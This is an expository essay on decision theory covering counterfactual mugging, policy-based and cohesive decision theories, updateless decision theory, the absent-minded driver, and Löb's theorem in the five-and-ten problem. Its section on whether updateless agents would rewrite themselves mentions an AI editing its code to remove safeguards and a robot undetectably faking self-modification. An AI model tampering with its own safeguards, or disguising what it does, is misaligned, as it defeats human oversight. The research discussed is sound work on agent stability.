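In the third problem, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a letter from him. He sends the letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

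Let p be the probability of termites before any letter comes, and suppose the predictor is never wrong.

| World | Letter? | Payoff | Weight, given what she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay, no termites | Yes | −$1,000 | 1 − p |
| Would pay, termites | No | −$1,000,000 | p |
| Would refuse, no termites | No | $0 | 1 − p |
| Would refuse, termites | Yes | −$1,000,000 | p |

When all four worlds are counted, refusing has a higher expected value than paying by $1,000 × (1 − p). If p is 0.1, a payer expects to lose $100,900 and a refuser $100,000. shminux reaches the same result and warns that the second world is easy to overlook because no letter arrives in it.

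Deleting the two worlds without a letter leaves one where the agent pays and loses $1,000, and one where she refuses and loses $1,000,000. Paying therefore looks better by $999,000, and a follower of EDT pays, although her payment does nothing about termites. Deleting worlds is only part of her mistake, because a follower of CDT deletes the same worlds and still refuses. The follower of CDT gives termites the same probability whichever act she supposes, so to her paying just costs $1,000.

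### Counterfactual mugging

World counting keeps the excluded worlds in all three problems. A fourth problem, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009 as counterfactual mugging, tests whether world counting is applied consistently. In Barnett's version, called the Curious Benefactor in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks you for $5. On heads, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the game and asks for the money.

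If the psychologist predicts perfectly, the full list gives

Would pay: 0.5 × −$5 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

Would refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

With the heads worlds deleted, paying is worth −$5 and refusing $0. Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse.

So does shminux, who calls the problem "trivial" in the comments on his post. He argues that someone who does not pay has higher utility in her world. This is true in the tails worlds, but over the whole list of worlds the payer is ahead by almost half a million dollars. He may have misread the problem, since he complained that the setup was unclear, and Jessica Taylor had given him a version that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. But he also said that neither the digit nor anything the predictor did made any difference.

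#### Can the verdicts be reconciled?

No uniform rule about excluded worlds gives all four of his answers. If he always kept them, he would pay the psychologist. If he always deleted them and compared what was left, he would take both transparent boxes, pay the blackmailer, and refuse to pay the driver.

He could instead ask why a world is missing. In the hitchhiker's case, the worlds in which she dies are missing partly because of what she would do in the city. In counterfactual mugging, the heads worlds are missing because of a coin toss that nothing about her influenced. If he holds fixed whatever her response could not have influenced and lets everything else vary with it, he gets his four verdicts. She should pay the driver, because a refuser would probably have died. She should take one transparent box, because the other box would probably have been empty if she were someone who takes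 both. She should refuse the blackmailer, because refusing saves $1,000 if she has no termites and costs nothing if she does. And she should keep her $5, because the coin is fixed at tails.

The rule is coherent, and shminux comes close to it when he says that the predictor "has no influence on the infestation, only on who receives the letter". But it relies on facts about what influences what, and he says world counting does not need causality. Adopting the rule would also mean giving up his argument about the hitchhiker. He favoured paying the driver because payers have higher expected utility before the trip, but the same reasoning favours paying the psychologist, since people who would pay have higher expected utility before the toss. So the verdicts are consistent, but not for the reason he gives.

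### Policies as causes

Barnett's thesis develops a theory that makes this use of causes openly. Policy-based causal decision theory retains CDT's interventions but applies them to the policy instead of the act:

PCDT(A) = sum over W of P(W | do(policy = A)) × U(W)

Here "policy = A" means being the kind of agent who does A in this problem. Barnett treats this as a physical fact with physical effects, and locates it in the earliest thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, such as a program's original source code or some of a person's neurons. In Newcomb's problem, the policy causes both the forecast and the act, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the policy has no effect on the lesion, so the agent smokes. This approach avoids Barnett's main complaint about FDT, which is that it requires supposing that a fixed computation gives an output it does not give.

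In exchange, the agents' history matters more. Suppose two students each build a player for the twins' dilemma, and both copy an algorithm that their professor wrote on a whiteboard. That writing is the common cause of both players' choices, so supposing a different policy for one player changes both choices, and the players should cooperate. Suppose instead that the professor only asked for agents that use the students' favourite decision theory, and the students happened to produce the same algorithm. Changing one player's policy then leaves the other player as it was, and by Barnett's formula each should defect. Under FDT they should cooperate in both cases, since they run the same computation.

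The formula does not settle what to do with an observation. In counterfactual mugging, one can set the coin to tails, since that is how it landed, or still treat heads and tails as equally likely. The agent refuses in the first case and pays in the second. Barnett decides between them by adding a rule that the agent should ignore whatever she has learned about events that happened after the policy came into existence and before the act, so she pays. But the rule doesn't cover a coin tossed before she was born, even if the psychologist's offer and the payoffs are the same, and it is hard to see why the date should matter so much.

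Barnett also considers whether such an agent will act as if she had always planned well, even when she may not have. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her, with $100 off for anyone who registered an interest last year. Registering and then joining was the best plan, but she can't remember whether she registered. If the probability that she did is r, joining is worth

r × $50 + (1 − r) × −$50 = $100r − $50

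so she should join only if r is at least one half. Barnett gets this answer by distinguishing policies only by the act she is now deciding on. Whether she registered is then a fact she is uncertain about, and the theory agrees with CDT.

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, had already argued that followers of CDT should take one box. He also argued that they should drink the toxin in the toxin puzzle, where someone wins a fortune by intending tonight to drink an unpleasant poison tomorrow, and keeps it whether or not he drinks. Ordinary causal diagrams leave out the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead to an act. Spohn's "reflexive" models include them, and in Newcomb's problem they are a common cause of the act and the forecast. As Barnett explains, Spohn then simplifies the diagram by removing this common cause and drawing an arrow from the act to the forecast. The arrow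 stands for the removed cause and does not mean that the act affects the past. Barnett suspects that the two theories are equivalent, but finds it unclear how Spohn would answer the psychologist.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrives at policies by considering people who would do better if they could commit themselves in advance. One example is Satan's Apple, from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She gains utility equal to the size of each piece she eats, but loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting each piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

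Arntzenius and his co-authors say that this is no mark against standard decision theory, because Eve would be fine if she could bind herself to stop. Meacham replies that this only shows she would be fine in some other situation. His alternative, cohesive decision theory, gives her the benefit of binding without the ability to bind. She considers strategies that cover every decision problem she might face and picks the one with the highest value of

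CoEU(S) = sum over W of P₀(W if S) × U₀(W)

P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and the "if" can be causal or evidential. She then does what she would have bound herself to do. Meacham also offers a version that uses her present utilities and averages over what she thinks her initial probabilities might have been.

Meacham uses a betting case from Arntzenius to show how much an observation can hurt a follower of EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. If she will win, she gets $2 by betting on the Red Sox instead of $1, and if she will lose, she loses $1 instead of $2. So the follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the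 ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. If the follower of EDT could bind herself beforehand, she would also bet on the Yankees every time. Under the evidential version of Meacham's theory, she does so without binding herself.

An obvious objection is that it seems unreasonable for an agent to act on her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities. He adds that what she has learned still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge. He finds P₀ most attractive when it is interpreted as the probabilities she ought to have with no evidence at all. Barnett objects that Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from an earlier time, not from a state of ignorance,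 and that Meacham doesn't explain why ignorance should be a good guide. Meacham ultimately rests his case on his theory's verdicts about particular cases, and he admits that some of them are counterintuitive. On his view, for example, an alcoholic who expects to start drinking if she visits a bar should go anyway, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

### Conditioning on a future policy

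A theory can evaluate policies and still delete worlds. Everitt and colleagues study agents who act repeatedly and learn something after each act, and they find two ways to extend EDT to this setting. An action-evidential agent predicts his next observation from his history so far and his next action. A policy-evidential agent predicts it from his history and everything he would do from now on, including in situations that may never arise:

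Action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action)

Policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, whole future policy)

They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. If he doesn't go, he may come across a kitten. Both kinds of agent would refuse to pet the kitten, just as followers of simple EDT refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion. The policy-evidential agent infers straight away that he probably isn't infected, because he is someone who would not pet a kitten, and he skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent can't draw that inference until he meets a kitten, so he goes to the doctor. A follower of CDT sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

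Everitt and colleagues prove that the distinction disappears for CDT. Intervening on future actions gives the agent no evidence about the present, so her prediction of the next observation depends only on her next action. The result does not apply to Barnett's theory, because Barnett intervenes on something that existed before the forecast, whereas Everitt and colleagues intervene on the actions.

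Both evidential formulas include the agent's history, so both kinds of agent discard the worlds it rules out. This is why neither will look into the opaque box. A policy-evidential agent chooses how to behave from now on, while an updateless agent also considers what she would have done if she had seen something else.

### Paying for worlds that are not actual

Someone who pays the psychologist $5 knows that the coin landed tails and that she will get nothing in return. This is easier to accept than it should be because the amount is small. If the psychologist asked for $900,000, the policy of paying would still have an expected value of $50,000 before the coin toss, so an updateless agent would hand over the money for the sake of a world she knows is not the actual one. Barnett calls this the biggest issue for the theory and cites Gandalf's advice that our only decision is how to use the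 time we have.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that agents who choose policies do better than agents who condition on their observations whenever the two methods disagree. An agent who chooses policies can always imitate one who conditions by choosing the matching policy, but the reverse isn't true. The mathematics is sound, because the best of a larger set of options can't be worse than the best of a smaller one. But the argument compares the agents' prospects before they observe anything. Someone who thinks the coin has made the heads worlds irrelevant will not accept that comparison, and among people who have already seen tails, those who refuse are $5 better off.

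Barnett admits having no compelling argument for paying in this case, and argues instead from Parfit's hitchhiker, where ignoring what one has learned makes a credible promise possible. That advantage is real, but it does not carry over to the psychologist's case. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, whereas nobody who pays the psychologist on tails has gained anything by it. The rule that fitted shminux's verdicts would also save the hitchhiker, without costing anyone $5.

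Demski and Garrabrant have a better case, a card game that they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging and that needs no gifted predictor. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Suppose, for example, that Bob then gives a probability q that the card is high, and Alice loses q² dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that any card she hides is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, q is always one half and she always loses 25 cents. When she holds a low card, she could save that 25 cents by showing it. Her only reason to hide it is to reduce her loss in the world where the card is high, and she can see that she isn't in that world. Many people will find it sensible to hide the card, though perhaps only because they imagine playing more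 than once.

One can also deny that the loss is certain by extending Neal's point about simulations in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who hears that the coin landed tails might be the psychologist's simulation. If she gives this a probability of one half and cares about the real person's money, then under CDT paying is worth 0.5 × −$5 + 0.5 × $1,000,000, the same $499,997.50 as before, even though she has deleted every world that doesn't fit her experience. But this won't rescue CDT everywhere. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) contains a proof that, in at least one simple problem, followers of CDT cannot reach the best advance policy under any theory of self-locating belief (belief about which person or copy one is) that meets certain conditions.

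A dishonest psychologist could also toss his coin until it lands tails and only then approach someone. Barnett answers that this would be a different decision problem, in which the agent would refuse. But the agent may not be able to tell which problem she is in. At the original prices, paying is the better policy if more than about one in 100,000 of these psychologists is honest. She is supposed to judge this from the standpoint she had before the meeting, but if she had never imagined such a game, she had no opinion then about how many psychologists cheat. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the updateless approach makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation.

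## Worlds as programs that contain the decision-maker

In August 2009, nine years before shminux's post on world counting, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a more exact way to list possible worlds. His LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats a possible world as a run of a computer program, and the decision-maker as a smaller program inside it. Dai wrote the post partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory, timeless decision theory, soon. *Timeline of decision theory* lists forerunners of Dai's idea in emails he sent to a mailing list in 1999 and 2006. The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT.

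### How the agent chooses

The agent knows its own source code, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and current sensory data, and must return an output Y. The question is what S should be, so running S to find Y doesn't answer it.

S contains a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on, some of which run S as one of their steps. It also contains a utility function over execution histories, which are complete records of what the programs do. On receiving X, the agent takes each possible output in turn, works out how the programs would probably run if S returned that output, and returns the one with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

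EU(Y on input X) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a list of histories, one for each world program, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run that way if S returns Y on input X. This is the usual weighted sum over worlds, with M as the weights. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition".

Someone who cares about the physical universe can treat it as another program that contains S. If she doesn't know which program it is, she puts all the candidates on the list. When her preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, they reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each history. But U covers the whole list at once and doesn't separately represent which program is real, so one can also read those probabilities as how much she cares about each program. Dai suggests that the default list should cover every mathematical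 structure, in case the physicist Max Tegmark is right that they all physically exist.

#### Logical links

If a world program runs S on input X, then returning Y instead of Z changes what the program does next. The agent's influence also extends to programs that never run S. If a program runs a different procedure, S′, that always gives the same output as S, the agent can take account of what S′ returns as well. S′ might also be linked more loosely to S, returning only the first digit of S's output or matching S on only some inputs.

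In the twins' dilemma, one twin runs S and the other runs S′. If the agent can work out that S and S′ are equivalent, it will see that returning "cooperate" leads to a history in which both twins cooperate, and it will cooperate to get the $1,000,000. As under FDT, the twins don't need the common origin that Barnett's theory requires. But equivalent programs can look very different, and no general method can decide whether any two programs always give the same output for the same input, so the agent benefits only from the equivalences it can find.

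FDT relies on the same links but represents them in a causal diagram, which Dai hoped to avoid. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Nate Soares as saying that Dai still hoped to apply ordinary conditional probabilities, of the kind EDT uses, to mathematical facts the agent has not yet worked out.

### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. In his version the predictor asks for money when the coin lands heads, and the agent begins with $100. The world program takes the coin's result and does the following:

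- On heads, it runs S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", it subtracts $100 from the balance.
- On tails, it runs the predictor's program to forecast what S would return on the input "heads". If the forecast is "give $100", it adds $10,000.

With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
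| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

So the agent gives the money even though its input is "heads", because the run on tails contains a forecast of the output the agent is choosing. The input only determines which calls to S that output will settle. It does not remove any program from the list, and the utility function still covers both runs.

The predictor need not be perfect. Giving costs $100 in half of the cases and may bring $10,000 in the other half, so it is the better output if it raises the probability of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point. The agent has to examine the predictor's program to find out whether it does. People who object to paying after the coin has landed will object here too, since writing the problem as a program only makes precise the standpoint they reject.

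### Updating without a rule for it

Dai uses an urn example to show how an agent who never deletes a world can still learn. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the world program draws all ten without replacement. Before each draw, it runs S on the colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. The score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn.

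There are 3,628,800 orders in which the balls can come out, and the agent wants the highest average score over all of them. The number it returns after a single red ball affects the score only in the orders that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is also red. With a logarithmic score, the best number to return is therefore 4/9. A Bayesian would get the same number by deleting the orders that begin with white and rescaling the rest, but this agent gets it without deleting any orders. In Dai's sample run the draws began red, red, white, white, and the agent's predictions were 1/2, 4/9, 3/8 and 3/7. Dai adds that the agent could approximate these numbers by brute force, generating random prediction rules and keeping the one with the best average score.

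The two methods diverge when an output affects runs in which the agent sees something else. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a biased coin to show how little can separate these cases from ones where the methods agree. All biases are equally likely beforehand, and the predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands heads, he asks for $10, and if it lands tails, he may pay $100.

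Suppose that he pays if the agent would have given the $10 after seeing the same practice tosses. If h is the probability of heads in the light of those tosses, giving is worth

(1 − h) × $100 − h × $10

so the agent gives only if h is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, h is 11/12 and it refuses. Now suppose instead that he pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of giving, averaged over every series of practice tosses it might have seen. Then it should give even after ten heads, because being willing to do so raises the payment on tails after any other series. The agent uses the evidence if the predictor does and ignores it if he doesn't.

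### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai had assumed that an agent that chose the best output for each input would get the best set of outputs overall. In February 2010 he published a counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must return A or B, and each gets $10 if their outputs differ.

From outside the game, it is clear that one copy should return A and the other B. But the copy with input 1 chooses only the output for input 1. To choose well, it must know what the other copy will return, and the other copy has the same problem. The reasoning that works well for the twins hinders the copies here, because it gives each one reason to expect that both will do the same thing.

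A designer could avoid this problem by making the copy with input 1 certain that the other will return B, and the copy with input 2 certain that the other will return A. Both would then choose correctly, but only because the designer had solved the game herself and written the answer into M.

Dai's correction was to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which is what earlier sections called a policy. His original rule is now known as UDT 1.0 and the corrected one as UDT 1.1. In McAllister's notation, with f for the mapping, UDT 1.1 maximises

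EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

and then returns whatever f prescribes for the input it has received. In Dai's game each copy sets its input aside and compares four mappings. Two of them tie for best, but the copies perform the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, for instance by alphabetical order. Each then looks up its own input.

UDT 1.0 can also settle on the worse of two ways to coordinate. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again after hearing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns probability r to the other choice being red, pressing red is worth $5 × r and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − r), so it presses red when r is above two thirds. If r starts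 above two thirds on both occasions, the agent presses red twice, which confirms its expectation. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and presses green both times.

The correction takes a lot of computation, because an agent with two possible outputs has 1,024 mappings to compare if it has ten possible inputs, and more than 10³⁰ if it has a hundred. The correction is unnecessary if the inputs are identical. Demski and colleagues point out that if nobody told the agent which attempt it was on, UDT 1.0 would press green every time, because a single output would determine both choices.

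### The absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver problem is difficult only because both intersections give the driver the same input. The driver scores 0 for leaving the road at the first intersection, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. As a world program, the problem runs S on the input "intersection" and, if the driver continues, runs S again on the same input. If S must return either "leave" or "continue", its best choice is "continue", which scores 1. If S can instead return a probability c of continuing, and the world program makes a fresh random draw at each intersection, the agent returns 2/3, the best value found earlier, for an expected score of 4/3, without having to work out which intersection it is at.

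A driver who does ask can end up wanting to abandon his plan. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the problem as a puzzle about sticking to a plan. Suppose the driver cannot randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, so leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he gets by continuing. As Piccione and Rubinstein remark, he wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. But if he is the sort of driver who leaves, he would have left at the first intersection, so this must be the first and he should continue after all.

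Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations on the road differ from those at the planning stage but do not conflict with them. One can check this for a driver who randomises. Suppose that he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so when he finds himself at an intersection, the probability that it is the first is 3/5. He now reconsiders what to do at this intersection only, and keeps to his plan at the other. Continuing from the first is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, which gives

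Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

The only value of c that gives him no reason to depart from the plan is 2/3. But this result depends on his assigning a probability of 3/5 to being at the first intersection. If he thought the two intersections equally likely, leaving would be worth 2 and continuing 1.5, so he would want to leave. Arbital's *Absentminded driver* observes that causal theories reach the best policy only in a complicated way, and that some versions never reach it.

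### Getting the same policies from CDT

The driver in this calculation follows CDT, since he holds fixed whatever his present act doesn't cause. He divides his belief among his possible locations in proportion to how often he expects to be in each, a rule that Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call generalised thirding. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, they ask how often this rule will lead followers of CDT to the policy they would have chosen in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that CDT with this rule is compatible with that policy whenever everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent.

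An unreliable predictor is not an exact copy, but one can sometimes describe him as if he used one. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 75% of the time. He might be tossing a coin, filling the opaque box at random on heads, and on tails simulating the agent and doing what the simulation's choice requires. The agent makes one choice on heads and two on tails, so generalised thirding gives her a probability of 1/3 of being the simulation. One-boxing then beats two-boxing by

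1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Cooper and colleagues extend this to stranger cases. Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora must choose twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

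F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Over two occasions, there are six simulations and one real Dorothea. So Dorothea should assign a probability of 6/7 to being one of the simulations, and act accordingly.

How far the method extends depends on the shape of F. If F is a suitable polynomial, as it is here, simulations can reproduce it exactly. If F is only continuous, a series of simulation models can come as close to it as one likes, and their best advance policies approach the true ones. If F is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can also assign the beliefs more directly, without imagining simulations. They prove that CDT then always permits the best advance policy, though it may permit others too. The method can fail where F jumps,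 as it would for a twin who cooperates only if your probability of cooperating is above one half. The impossibility proof mentioned earlier concerns a problem with a jump.

This agreement requires Dorothea to be 6/7 sure that she is one of the simulations, even if Theodora is not simulating anybody. That belief may be hard to take seriously. UDT does not require it, although it does require M.

### The missing mathematical intuition

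McAllister's statement of UDT requires only that M's values be non-negative and sum to 1 for each input and output. Almost any behaviour is consistent with these conditions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent will take both boxes if its M makes the forecast independent of the agent's output. It will take one box only if M gives a high probability to the predictor's program matching S. UDT's well-known verdicts therefore depend on a sensible M, and Dai did not say how to build one.

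Besides the lack of computing power, M has to deal with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about consequences of one's knowledge that one has not yet worked out. S is a fixed program, so its output on input X is already determined, although the agent doesn't know it yet. For every other output, M must work out how the world would run if S returned it, even though S does not. These suppositions are called logical counterfactuals, and FDT needs them too. The agent must also take into account what it knows about itself. In an example from LessWrong, people know they are unlikely to walk straight into a wall, and the agent's expectations about its own behaviour elsewhere enter its calculation in the same way. Later researchers have tried to replace M with a search for proofs about what each output would lead to, or with probabilities for mathematical facts that the agent learns over time.

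Dai himself listed other gaps. He called expected utility a placeholder because nobody had shown that averaging is the right response to uncertainty about mathematics. He also left open how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Someone may want nobody to go hungry, but a program's history consists of computational steps, with no labels for people or meals.

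Another question is whether the agent should use its current mathematical beliefs or those of its earlier self. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests that UDT is really about limited computing power. An agent can't think through every useful commitment as soon as it exists, so it makes them retroactively, once it sees their value. Dai's theory goes further and has the agent defer to its earlier self's beliefs about logic as well as about the world. This is odd, because the earlier self had not done the calculations. Demski and colleagues make the same complaint about one leading way to supply the probabilities. Under it, an agent that has had no time to think can believe almost anything, so the commitments it would have made are more or less arbitrary. They would like the agent to use the results of later thinking whenever that is advantageous, as the agent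 with the biased coin uses the practice tosses, but they have not found a way to ensure this.

### Would an updateless agent rewrite itself?

An updateless agent should have no wish to modify itself, unlike a follower of CDT who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, because it already does what it would have bound itself to do. As far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published a proof of this until 2025. They wanted one partly because an AI system that can edit its own code might remove its safeguards. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, by analogy with a pattern that repeats across a floor.

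Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. Suppose a robot's policy is to take a soldering iron to its own circuits today so that it will refuse some request tomorrow. Under another policy, it only pretends to solder, in a way that no observer could detect, and refuses tomorrow anyway. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour, so they have the same expected utility. Since UDT 1.1 can choose either, it never strictly prefers the one that involves soldering.

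Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent who settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. A realistic agent must do some new thinking when it reaches a situation, and cannot predict exactly what it will decide. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it chooses one response at a time. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the button example, and then it would have reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. To rule this out and complete the proof, one can assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its acts also looks at least as good when judged singly. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

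Their most informative theorem has the agent reason about its later choice without knowing what it will be. Each act of self-modification can change only one other response and cannot set off further modifications. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

value of rewriting a later response

= value of pretending to rewrite it, if the later response is the new one anyway

≤ value of the best act now with the best later response

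≤ value of the best act now with whatever the agent will choose later

The result depends mostly on the last step, which requires the agent to value its own future decision at least as highly as the best response available, before it knows which response that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The step also requires that the later response that looks best by itself is the one that goes best with the act chosen now. This excludes much of the coordination problem that led Dai to UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues present the results as sketches and describe the limits on self-modification as severe. They show that an updateless agent has no motive to tamper with its own judgment if it already trusts that judgment and is in a fair world without coordination problems.

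### Dai's doubts

Dai has become less confident in UDT than some of those who built on it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he is unsure whether it "is even on the right track". He suggests that academic philosophers might have taken more interest in FDT, which he regards as a variant of UDT, if its supporters had presented this line of thought as raising new puzzles rather than as a clear advance. He lists seven puzzles, including how to define logical counterfactuals, and knows of no definitive solution to any of them.

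Some of the puzzles concern what goes into the utility function, U. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there will be one copy of an agent (heads) or two (tails), and each copy can buy a $1 ticket that pays $1.80 on tails. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. UDT doesn't use that probability, but its choice depends on how U treats copies. If U adds up their winnings, buying is worth 0.5 × −$1 + 0.5 × $1.60, a gain of 30 cents. If U averages them, buying is worth 0.5 × −$1 + 0.5 × $0.80, a loss of 10 cents. UDT thus turns a dispute about probability into a difference in preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where the preferences are supposed to come from.

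U is also defined over what happens in each program without marking any of the people in it as "me". Someone who is about to be copied may want the copies to share her money equally, while each copy may later prefer to have all of it. Her values are then unstable in just the way UDT is meant to prevent. UDT avoids the problem by excluding such self-centred values, but people seem to have them.

Another puzzle is that followers of UDT can end up poorer than followers of CDT, although UDT's supporters often recommend it on the ground that its followers end up richer. Suppose that 99% of a large population follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs and play the twins' game once. The followers of UDT cooperate, because their choices are linked and they would get only $1,000 each if they all defected. They can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.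 The followers of CDT defect and can expect 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $991,000, so they have no reason to convert.

Dai's last worry about using UDT is that it was designed for agents who can read their own source code. For these agents, whether another program will match their output is a well-defined mathematical question, even if it is hard to answer. A person has no such code to read. She may suspect that a stranger reasons as she does, but UDT provides no method for turning that suspicion into a probability.

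## Proving what each action would lead to

An agent that can read its own source code could try to do without M, Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition", by proving theorems. For each act a, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form

If I do a, the utility is u

and then takes the act with the best proven result. It needs no probabilities, because such a proof covers every world in which its axioms hold and it does a.

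The programmer Vladimir Slepnev worked out a version of this procedure with Vladimir Nesov and published it in 2011 as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program returns and about what is provable in PA.

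Newcomb's problem can be written as a short world program that calls the agent's program twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to work out the payoff. The code implies that the payoff is $1,000,000 if the agent's program returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "two boxes", whatever else is true of the agent. An agent that proves these two results, and no others, takes one box.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein count it as an advantage that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are. A proof about the agent's act can also cover any other program that provably gives the same output.

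### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose that an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that decides as follows:

1. Spend some time searching for proofs of "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

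The world program pays out whichever bill the agent takes. If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof in favour of the $5 and take the $10.

The trouble comes from how formal logic treats the word "if". A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so whenever P is false, the statement is true whatever Q is. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. When an agent takes the $5 instead of the $10, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is therefore true, and so is "if the agent takes the $10, Santa Claus appears".

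Now consider this statement:

S: If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.

An agent that finds a proof of S will take the $5, because $5 is better than nothing. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent does not take the $10. A proof like this is called spurious because it validly proves that an act has a bad result, but the conclusion is true only because the agent never does the act. The reasoning so far shows only that S is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem then shows that S is provable.

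### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. It applies to PA and to other systems that can express claims about their own proofs. With □P standing for "P is provable in PA", the theorem, as stated by Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, is:

If "□P → P" is provable in PA, then P is provable in PA.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that a proof of P would make P true, then PA proves P. PA can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the guarantee seems modest. If P is "0 = 1", the guarantee amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, meaning that no contradiction is provable in it. If PA proved this claim, it would also prove that 0 = 1. Levine notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

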